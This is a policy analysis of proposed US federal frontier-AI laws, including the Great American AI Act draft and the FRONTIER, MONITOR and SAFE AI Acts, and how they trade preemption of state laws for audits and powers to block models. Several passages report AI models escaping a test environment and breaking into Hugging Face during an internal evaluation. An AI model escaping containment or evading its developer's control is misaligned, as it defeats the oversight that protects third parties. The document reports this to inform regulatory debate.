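The draft would have frozen state laws before the federal audit requirements began. If Congress had enacted it on July 1, 2027, states would have had to stop enforcing the preempted laws that day. CAISI would have had until late December to set up a channel for incident reports. Developers would not have needed a federal safety framework or an auditor until July 1, 2028. The freeze, the federal reporting duties, the audits and CAISI's new statutory powers would all have expired on July 1, 2030.

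States would give up three years of enforcement in exchange for two years of the main federal duties, enough time for about four rounds of audits. During the first year, no law would require frontier developers in California to have a safety framework, though they would still have to publish a report with each new model. Illinois would lose its first audits, due in 2028.

Even this schedule would be ambitious. The Commerce Department could take two months to establish CAISI in its new form and three more to appoint a director. CAISI would then have about seven months to write licensing rules, evaluate applicants and license enough auditors for every large developer. If it ran late, the freeze would continue anyway. The sponsors could avoid this by delaying the freeze until the audits began.

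The draft handles the end of the trade better than the beginning. The federal audits and the freeze on state law expire together, so companies that want to keep preemption have to return to Congress, which can ask for stricter duties in exchange. If Congress does nothing, states can probably enforce their old laws again, unless they have repealed them. Trahan's office praises the sunset for "forcing Congress to remain engaged".

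A future Congress could extend the freeze on state AI laws past its sunset date and let the audits lapse. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. The draft itself would extend an expiring cybersecurity law from 2026 to 2035.

A court could also strike down one half of the bargain and keep the other. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the draft's technical errors, points out that the draft has no clause on what happens if a court strikes down part of it. Courts normally leave the rest of a statute in force. If a developer persuaded a court that the disclosure duties were unconstitutional, perhaps as compelled speech, the states might remain bound by the freeze without the main thing they got in return. Congress could prevent this by specifying that neither half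 applies without the other.

### The case for building federal capacity

Bullock's best argument for the federal half of the draft is that an agency should start building expertise before an emergency, because it can't acquire what it needs in a few months. AI could raise extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the government may need to regulate it heavily, and only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority to do that well.

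The audit rules show how state and federal capacity differ. Illinois gives no agency explicit power to define its audit standards. The Commerce Department has decades of experience with technical rules, and under the draft, the department's CAISI could define a proper audit and remove auditors who did not meet the standard.

This assumes the department would make an effort. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and CAISI has had trouble keeping directors and staff. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to enforce it, the draft is "just words on paper". Bullock replies that even an idle office would be useful, because a later administration that took the risks seriously would already have the legal powers it needed.

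The three-year expiry greatly weakens that reply. An administration that took office in January 2029 would have had about 18 months to use the powers in the example above. The expiry may also discourage experts from joining CAISI or building an auditing business, because both would depend on another act of Congress.

The capacity argument also supports only the audit half of the trade. Congress could fund CAISI, license auditors and give the Commerce Department rulemaking power while leaving every state law in force. The main drawback would be some duplicate filing. The bill included the freeze mainly because Obernolte wanted it. He had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan came to support the bill after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities.

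### Replacing matching rules, and losing future ones

A fairer version of the trade would be one-to-one preemption, in which federal law overrides state law only on the subjects it covers. The federal government would take over frontier frameworks, incident reports and audits, and states would keep their power over everything else. Bullock considers this "a very reasonable compromise" and predicts that most of the AI safety community, along with child safety advocates and others, would then support the draft or stop opposing it.

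The sponsors evidently wanted more than that. Besides AB 2013, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists part of a California law that requires AI companies with over a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Voluntary federal standards would replace that requirement.

The draft would not fully replace the three state frontier laws, but it would probably be stronger overall once it was running. Public audit reports and protection for employees who warn of dangers that break no law would be real losses. However, the draft would cover all 50 states, require auditors to judge whether safeguards work, and let officials demand better frameworks. If it had preempted only those three laws and its duties had started on time, the states would have had a fairly good deal.

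Bullock worries more about the freeze's effect on future state laws. Stricter rules may become politically possible as models become more capable, and a freeze from 2027 to 2030 could block whatever states would have passed after a serious incident. States could still regulate how AI is used, but by then a danger might have to be fixed in training.

Another concern is lock-in. Congress is slow to legislate, so a federal framework written in 2026 could remain the only one long after it became inadequate. The draft's rulemaking power partly addresses this, because the Commerce Department could raise its standards without a new statute. But the department would not have to raise them, and it could not add powers the statute lacks, such as blocking a release. The risk of lock-in would be modest if the department used its rulemaking power and the freeze expired on schedule, but if neither happened,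 the states would have no way to respond.

### Support and opposition in both parties

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan described the state laws as serious work but argued that AI risks cross state lines: "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." This is a good reason to extend protection to every state, but it doesn't explain why a state that wants more protection shouldn't be able to add it.

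The Republican case put more weight on competition. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana warned that with 50 different laws, Americans could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China." She also said the bill would let states and parents continue to protect children, although its effect on chatbot laws is uncertain. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, was more cautious, calling the draft "an encouraging first step" and saying he wanted to hear from the people it would affect.

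Some outside groups were more enthusiastic. In *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, written for the Lexington Institute, Steidler called the Act arguably the most important action Congress had ever taken on AI. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports supporters' view that one national baseline would help innovation and reduce fragmentation.

Allison Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that preemption had brought Trahan significant criticism even before the draft's release, so Democratic opposition was predictable. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock asks which bill does, given that most other federal proposals have been far more timid.

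Some Republicans opposed federal preemption, which Representative Chip Roy of Texas called a "non-starter". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. The draft may therefore have had too much regulation for the president, who would have had to sign it.

Outside Congress, the tech industry group NetChoice complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets. The leaders of two unions, representing teachers and flight attendants, gave the draft a "hard no" and called it "a giveaway to the AI industry". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return".

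Haworth's description of the ceiling is accurate for laws on development. "Nothing in return" is unfair to the draft as a whole, which would impose heavier duties on frontier developers than any state does. But it is a reasonable complaint from people who care mainly about child safety or civil rights, because the draft would put some state laws on those subjects at risk and offers no new federal protection in their place.

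Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action supported the independent auditors but thought "the states should continue to lead on AI protections". Many observers doubted that the draft could get through committee or the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had publicly introduced. He still opposed passing it as written, because he thought its broad preemption would do more harm than the framework would do good. He wanted narrower preemption, a penalty for ignoring auditors and better whistleblower protection. Trahan's office had signaled that it might accept the last two. Bullock also criticized opponents who rejected the draft outright and offered no alternative, since without a statute the executive branch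 would keep handling dangerous models case by case, as it had with Anthropic's that June.

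## Later bills in Congress: from overriding state laws to leaving them in force

Between June and December 2026, members of Congress who wanted preemption offered more and more federal regulation in return. In June, senators discussed overriding state AI laws in exchange for child-safety and deepfake laws. By September, a Senate draft paired preemption with a federal power to block unsafe models. By early December, the three most serious bills on frontier AI, none of which Congress had passed, would all have created that power while leaving stricter state laws in force.

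### Two attempts in the Senate

Senator Marsha Blackburn led the June talks. She had pulled out of the last-minute compromise on the 2025 moratorium and then helped defeat the moratorium. She discussed an exchange in which Congress would override state AI laws and pass federal laws on child safety and deepfakes (realistic fakes of a person's face or voice). Neither kind of federal law would give the government access to frontier models.

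The trade made some political sense. The White House had already proposed to spare state child-safety laws from preemption, presumably because overriding them would be unpopular. A federal child-safety law would offer parents more than that exemption. But child-safety rules can't replace the state frontier laws. If Congress had preempted SB 53 in return for a deepfake law, singers would have had better protection for their voices, but no developer would have had a legal duty to publish a safety framework.

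By September, senators were discussing a much larger federal role. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes talks between John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have created a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

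A duty of care could be much stronger than anything in SB 53, which can do little about a company whose framework promises very little. Under a duty of care, a company's design choices could be unlawful regardless of what it had promised. The duty's effect would have depended on who could sue and what counted as enough care, but the senators had published no text.

They also disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Such an agreement would have been close to the exchange OpenAI proposed in March 2025, except that companies would have had to give access and could have lost the right to release a model.

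Cruz had championed the 2025 moratorium, so even discussing a power to block models was a large concession for him. Still, the talks moved slowly. Before the August recess, Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September he said only that the committee might hold one.

Other senators wanted to act sooner. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill. But Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement among lawmakers about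 what to do.

### The FRONTIER Act's treatment of state law

In the House, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after releasing their draft of the Great American AI Act. That draft would have frozen for three years nearly all state laws specifically regulating AI development. The new bill's preemption was much narrower but apparently had no expiry date.

According to the section-by-section summary from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. States would keep general laws, laws protecting minors, rules on how people deploy and use AI, and rules on state purchases of AI.

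Of the four state laws from the previous section, only SB 53 would clearly be at risk of preemption. California's law on training-data summaries isn't about catastrophic risk. The Texas ban on developing certain abusive systems and Idaho's chatbot law don't concern frontier audits or incident reports. This scope is close to the one-to-one preemption Bullock had recommended.

The word "new" makes it unclear whether the bill would override existing state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over new state laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act already exist, so they might survive under that reading. But the sponsors' summary lists all three as examples of what the clause targets. If the sponsors meant to displace them, a company and a state attorney general could spend a long time in court over whether "new" excludes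 them.

The clause may also have left states more room than its sponsors intended. As summarized, it doesn't expressly preempt a state prohibition on developers releasing unreasonably dangerous models, such as the one proposed in SB 1047, because that prohibition doesn't regulate transparency, audits or incident reports. A company could still argue that the prohibition conflicted with the federal scheme.

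The bill dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower section, so any state whistleblower protections it preempted would have had no federal replacement. California might be able to keep its protections because they fall outside the three areas, but a company would probably argue that they were part of a statute Congress meant to displace.

The states also faced a delay before all the federal requirements applied. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have given developers a year after enactment to publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor. They would also have had to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, but not until a year after the government first licensed one with room for a new client. If that licensing took 18 months, developers could have waited two and a half years after enactment to hire a verifier.

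The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, includes its comment and one from Bullock, who called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Bullock had argued that same month that the earlier draft would do more harm than good as written. The new bill's narrower preemption was one of the main differences between the two.

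### What Washington would have got in July

The bill's requirements increased with a company's revenue and AI spending. Any company that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would need a licensed verifier as well.

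The lower revenue threshold would cover some companies that the state laws treat as small. California doesn't count a developer with $100 million in yearly revenue as large, however much it spends, but the bill would require a framework and an audit from such a developer if it had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company with almost no revenue would still be exempt from those duties. The bill would also let officials raise these thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became much cheaper to train.

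Verifiers would have had access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have reported at least every six months. They would also have had to assess a company's internal use of its models. Companies could have imposed security rules, but verifiers would have had to report any serious limits on their access. That requirement is useful because it would have let officials tell a thorough review from one in which the company had withheld important files.

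The largest addition was an emergency power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

If a licensed verifier found that a model gave a tester expert help with a biological weapon, and thought the risk imminent, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then stop the release that day, but wouldn't have to. Only the largest developers would have a verifier with this duty. Under OpenAI's 2025 offer and its 2026 blueprint, the company could have released the model despite such a finding.

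The power may also be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition would cover any model that presently carries such a risk, even if nobody expected an attack soon. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, but the definition provides little basis for doing so.

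Companies would gain procedural protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The secretary would have to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and would bear the burden of justifying it at an expedited hearing. A company could then go to court. According to the sponsors' summary, such an order would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another export-control letter issued on those grounds, although officials might give a different reason.

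The July bill was therefore a real exchange. It would have given the government audits and the power to stop a model, given companies one set of frontier rules and a fair hearing, and taken control of three subjects away from the states. But it would not have required developers to hand a model to CAISI or any other government tester.

### Three bills that leave stricter state laws alone

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would no longer preempt stronger state laws, and two newer bills would also leave those laws in force. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his release on Targeted News Service.

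| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models or companies | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| What a model must pass | Nothing before release | No binding federal safety standard | Federal approval before release | Government standards, before internal use or release |
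| Power to block a model | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Yes | Yes, including by refusing approval | Commerce secretary |
| Stricter state frontier laws | Overridden on three subjects | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Republican sponsors | 3 | None | None | 1 |

Hashim and colleagues call the three newer versions' treatment of state law "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They think SAFE is the strongest and the revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

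MONITOR would create a licensing system, in which a model stays off the market until an official approves it. FRONTIER would instead give the government an emergency power, so a model could go on sale unless an official acted to stop it. If the regulator were underfunded and slow, dangerous models could reach the public under FRONTIER, while MONITOR could leave companies waiting to sell models that are safe.

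Hashim and colleagues suggest that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. It could also be an improvement for developers if it came with published criteria and deadlines, neither of which OpenAI had while it waited for approval of GPT-5.6. But a company under informal pressure can refuse and risk losing in court, and a licensing law would remove that option.

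Schiff had argued for outside oversight of this kind in September. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) describes placing "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" as one of the most promising ideas. Schiff wanted a law because voluntary monitoring reaches only the companies that agree to it. MONITOR relies on private organizations for oversight, whereas SAFE gives that role to the government.

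### Government evaluators inside AI companies

SAFE would give the government the deepest access of any of these bills. Government evaluators would work inside frontier developers and test each model before the company deployed it to customers or its own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

CAISI currently gets access to a model only if and when the company decides to share it. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and took most of the benchmark results on trust. Someone stationed at the company could follow a model through training, ask for a failed test to be repeated, and compare what engineers say with what the company promises in its safety framework. The company would also find it harder to present a finished model three weeks before launch, when any serious finding would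 disrupt the schedule.

The rule on internal deployment matters because a company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. Employees may already be using it to write code or run experiments, with access to the company's systems. A test just before public release would come months too late to prevent an accident during this internal use.

OpenAI's July incident might fall outside the rule, however. The two models that broke into Hugging Face escaped during an internal evaluation. A company could reasonably argue that an evaluation isn't a deployment, because its purpose is to decide whether to deploy the model. In that case, SAFE would not have required a government test first. Evaluators on site might still have noticed that the test environment was insecure, but only if checking it was part of their job.

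They might also catch failures that no model test can reveal, such as Anthropic leaving biological-weapon filters off contractor chats for nearly a year.

The proposal's value would depend on whether evaluators could inspect weights and activations, read internal test results, and report a concern without the company's approval. Working on site doesn't guarantee any of this. An on-site evaluator with an ordinary user account would learn less than an outsider with a helpful-only model and the right to fine-tune it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, and SAFE's access would be much less useful if a company had a similar veto over government evaluators.

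Unlike any other bill, SAFE would also let CAISI make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models design their successors without human direction.

That power would be nearly impossible to enforce without good access. Outsiders can't see how much of a company's research its models are doing, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative on this question. Government staff on site could look at the computing logs and ask researchers who had made which decisions. They would still need an agreed way to measure capability growth, which doesn't exist yet.

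Placing officials inside companies is unusual but has precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at American power plants, and limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't become too close to the staff. This risk would be greater for AI evaluators, because the companies they inspected could offer them jobs at several times their government pay.

Cost is another obstacle. If CAISI put ten evaluators in each of five companies, at $300,000 a year per evaluator including equipment and travel, it would spend $15 million a year, at least as much as its entire current budget. Unless Congress spent far more than it does now, the government would have too few staff to use its right of access.

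The arrangement would also give the executive branch permanent access to information about every leading AI company. Evaluators could learn one company's training methods and, accidentally or deliberately, pass them to another. CAISI's move toward the White House makes this more worrying, because an administration that wanted to favor one developer would know a great deal about all of them. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises strong oversight "and due process", which would have to include limits on what evaluators could share.

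Finally, SAFE would let the secretary issue emergency orders to halt models almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress enacted the bill on July 1, 2027, most duties would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office. The Trump administration could therefore halt models, but its successor would run most of the testing meant to inform that decision.

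### How a federal floor would work with the state laws

Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling", which makes the 18-month delay much less of a problem. California could keep enforcing SB 53 in the meantime, and the Illinois audits would begin in 2028 as planned. If SAFE preempted state laws instead, developers would face neither state nor federal rules until the federal ones took effect.

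A federal floor also needn't make companies do everything twice. Illinois already has to accept a federal standard in place of its own act if the audits are comparable. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organizations, so either might qualify. SAFE is less likely to qualify, because Illinois might not regard testing by government employees as an independent audit of the company. Under any of the bills, California could accept federal incident reports in place of the ones it requires if the reporting rules were equivalent.

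The states would then give up duplicate rules voluntarily, and they could reinstate them if the federal version weakened. This would give companies that mainly want to avoid repeated paperwork much of what they seek from preemption, but it would not help a company that wants assurance that no state will ever adopt a stricter rule.

The bills could still displace some state law by accident, as the car-safety statute did in *Geier*. A developer with a federal license under MONITOR might argue that California could not ban a model the federal government had approved. To avoid this, Congress could state that approval sets a minimum and doesn't protect a developer from stricter state rules or lawsuits.

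SAFE goes further on lawsuits by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Hugging Face, for example, would have a much clearer claim against OpenAI. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 offer would have given liability protections to companies that cooperated.

### Why the new bills dropped preemption

Dangerous incidents made stronger federal rules easier to support. In June, Representative Erin Houchin warned that 50 different state laws could make Americans fall behind China. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, she pointed out that an AI system had escaped its developer's test environment that same week, and her statement was mostly about making sure companies couldn't hide such incidents (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Jacobs and Beyer also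 cited recent incidents when they released the SAFE outline in November.

These events explain the new powers to block models better than they explain the treatment of state law. A legislator alarmed by an escaped model could still want one strong federal regulator and no state ones, which was roughly the position of the September Senate draft.

The criticism of Trahan's June draft is a more direct explanation. Unions, child-safety groups and many Democrats had opposed the bill because of its preemption clause, though some of them liked its safety rules. Narrowing the clause in July won over several critics at once. Trahan would have had good reason to expect that dropping it would win more support, and she had less reason than before to protect a compromise with a Republican majority.

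The November elections changed that last calculation. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which would let them pass a bill in the House without offering preemption to win Republican votes. The timing of the proposals fits this explanation. The September Senate draft and a bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers in October would both have overridden state laws. The SAFE outline came out on November 19, about two weeks after the vote, and the other two bills had been proposed by early December.

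But the elections can't be the whole explanation, because SAFE has a Republican sponsor who also wants to keep state authority. Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". She represents Utah, where a White House memo helped defeat a Republican bill on frontier AI earlier in the year. At least some conservatives, then, want to defend state authority even against a president of their own party.

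Public opinion may push other Republicans in the same direction. A Transformer poll found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. In the same series, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. His argument leaves preemption open, since a Republican could accept it and still insist on a single national standard.

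### What the companies object to

The companies' main concern is how much discretion the government would have. Anthropic's draft bill would limit that discretion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

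Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a company and its models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The company could pay them, but not based on the results. The draft would also preempt some state laws. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and said the text put into legal form the framework the company had promoted since June.

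SAFE would let the government set the safety standard, test the model and decide whether to block it. Anthropic would separate those jobs and allow a block only in extreme cases. Its experience in June gives it an obvious reason to prefer this. The drawback is that a model can be quite dangerous before anyone can show that a disaster is imminent, and by the time they can, it may be too late for a block to help.

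OpenAI's blueprint would give the government even less control, since CAISI would test the most capable models but could not stop a release. Both MONITOR and SAFE would let the government stop one. OpenAI wanted automatic permission to release if CAISI missed its deadline, and a licensing system without such a rule would expose companies to the delay they fear. A delay does less competitive harm when every American developer faces the same one, but Chinese companies would not face it.

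Another objection is the risk to trade secrets. The industry group NetChoice had complained about the private auditors in the Great American AI Act, and government employees with desks inside each company would see more than those auditors would. Some industry officials had wanted to limit the government's access to models under the June testing order to 14 days, and they would presumably find permanent access much harder to accept.

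Representative Scott Peters supported the July bill partly because it offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Companies could fairly say that the new bills add federal rules without removing state ones. As long as the state frontier laws remain so similar, the extra cost comes mostly from duplicate filing and audits.

### Whether access still has a price

The new bills show that members of Congress can draft a law that forces companies to provide deep access without offering them relief from state law. Since such a law would compel companies to cooperate, the bills disprove one argument for the trade, that Congress must offer preemption to get access.

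It is unclear whether they can pass such a law, because they need votes from members who may want preemption for its own sake. The best evidence available is who has sponsored the bills. The July FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state laws on three subjects, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Its revised version has no Republican sponsors. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not joined the new bill. The three newer bills have one Republican sponsor among them, Maloy.

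This pattern is what one would expect if Republicans required preemption in return for their support, but it is far from conclusive. Obernolte may object to other changes in the bill, some Republicans may not have had time to sign on, and the comparison involves only a handful of people.

Democratic control of Congress wouldn't remove the need to trade preemption for access to frontier models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. He has repeatedly asked for preemption, and his administration can already get models tested without a statute. SAFE would give his commerce secretary new emergency powers, but the White House has shown little sign that it thinks it needs them.

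Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so unless Congress enacts the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act within weeks, both will lapse in early January 2027 and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The current versions are therefore closer to opening positions than final offers. A sponsor who leaves state law alone in December can still offer preemption in the spring, and would probably get more in exchange for it than in July.

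Preemption has not been enough to pass a bill either. The 2025 moratorium failed, and the September draft has not become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). When the FRONTIER Act came out in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the country needed a bill that could pass in the current Congress and get the president's signature. The act had sponsors from both parties and a preemption clause, but Congress has not passed it.

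## Earlier federal laws that tied preemption to federal review: medical devices, chemicals and airlines

Congress has exchanged preemption for federal oversight before, often in industries whose products can kill people. Under the medical device and chemical laws, how much state law is preempted depends on how far federal review of a product has progressed. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempted state law without any such review, for reasons that mostly don't apply to frontier AI.

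### Medical devices

Until the 1970s, the federal government approved new drugs but left new medical devices largely to the states. Then the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device used by about 2.2 million American women, caused serious infections and several deaths. California had already begun to require state approval for new devices. In 1976 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to review devices and barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

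The riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, can reach the market through full premarket approval or through clearance. To approve a device, the FDA must find a "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. For clearance, the maker only has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 hours on a clearance.

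Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 after her pacemaker failed, probably because of a defect in the wire that carried its signal to her heart. The FDA had cleared the wire in 1982. Lohr sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under Florida law, and the company argued that federal law barred the suit. The Supreme Court let her claims about the wire's design proceed by a vote of 9–0, and her claims about its manufacture and warnings by 5–4, according to the Federalist Society.

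The Court reasoned that clearance is "focused on equivalence, not safety". If the older device was dangerous, a new one could be just as dangerous and still pass. The FDA had not required the wire to take any particular form, so there was no federal design requirement for a Florida jury to contradict. The agency had also warned Medtronic that calling the wire officially approved would be misleading.

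*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery, and he needed bypass surgery. This device had full approval, and the Court ruled 8–1 that federal law barred the claims before it. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims patients lost, including those over design, testing, labeling and marketing, to the extent that they would add to the federal requirements. The ruling didn't depend on how the catheter was used, but Riegel might have lost at trial anyway, because his doctor had used it against the label's advice and inflated it beyond its rated pressure.

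According to the opinion (on FindLaw), full approval counts as a federal requirement because the FDA examines the particular device and decides that it is safe enough, and the maker then can't change the design, manufacturing process or label in a way that affects safety without the agency's permission. Justice Scalia added that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not those it helped, whereas the FDA weighs both. Patients can still sue under state law if the maker broke the FDA's rules.

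Makers of fully approved devices gained the most from this. A patient hurt by one generally can't recover damages from a maker that followed federal rules, and the 1976 law created no federal compensation to replace the lost claim. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought it implausible that Congress had silently taken away injured consumers' right to sue in a consumer protection law passed in response to the Dalkon Shield.

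But full approval is rare. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and fully approved 32, or about 1% of the total. It had never been able to keep up with the full reviews that Congress expected. Because preemption of these claims depended on full review, the backlog left most patients able to bring them. The Great American AI Act, by contrast, would have frozen state laws on schedule even if CAISI had not yet licensed any auditors.

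Congress probably didn't plan this match between preemption and scrutiny, which followed from the Court's interpretation of the word "requirement". Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result in *Riegel*, wrote that the clause covered more than Congress had foreseen. If Congress wants the same match for AI, it would be wise to write it into the statute.

### Evidence that arrives after approval

The Court applied the same reasoning to pesticides in June 2026. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, the Court ruled 7–2 that federal law barred the claim because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved a label with no cancer warning and Monsanto had to use that label.

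The majority distinguished claims about a pesticide's safety from claims about whether it works. The EPA reviews a label's safety warnings when it registers the product, so state law can't require different ones. Preemption did not extend to claims about effectiveness, because the EPA doesn't review effectiveness at that stage. The Court had already let farmers' suits over ineffective pesticides go ahead in 2005.

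The ruling blocked thousands of state lawsuits against Monsanto, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026). The law firm Dechert points out that it may also affect over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which are covered by federal laws with similar clauses. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains that states can still generally regulate pesticides more strictly than the EPA does, except for labels. For example, a state could ban Roundup.

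Durnell also raised the question of what happens when new evidence of danger appears after approval, a problem that would be worse for AI. An international cancer agency classified Roundup's active ingredient as a probable carcinogen in 2015, decades after the EPA first approved the label. The majority answered that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, that anyone can petition the EPA, and that the agency must review each registration every 15 years. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected that the ruling left the plaintiff without a remedy.

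Large language models have existed for less than fifteen years. Even an excellent reviewer would have to reassess a frontier model much sooner than that.

### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act is the closest precedent for the AI bargain. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate its 2016 reform and now works at the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), recalled that chemical manufacturers supported the reform largely to avoid a patchwork of state laws. In return, the EPA got more oversight of their products.

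The preemption section in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* takes effect in steps. Once the EPA publishes the hazards and uses it will examine in evaluating a high-priority chemical, states can't adopt new restrictions on the chemical for those hazards and uses, though they can keep enforcing existing ones. This pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or its deadline passes, whichever comes first. The EPA normally has three years from the start of an evaluation and can take six more months.

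If the EPA makes a final determination that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, or its own restrictions take effect, federal law displaces existing state restrictions as well as new ones. This again applies only to the hazards and uses that the EPA covered.

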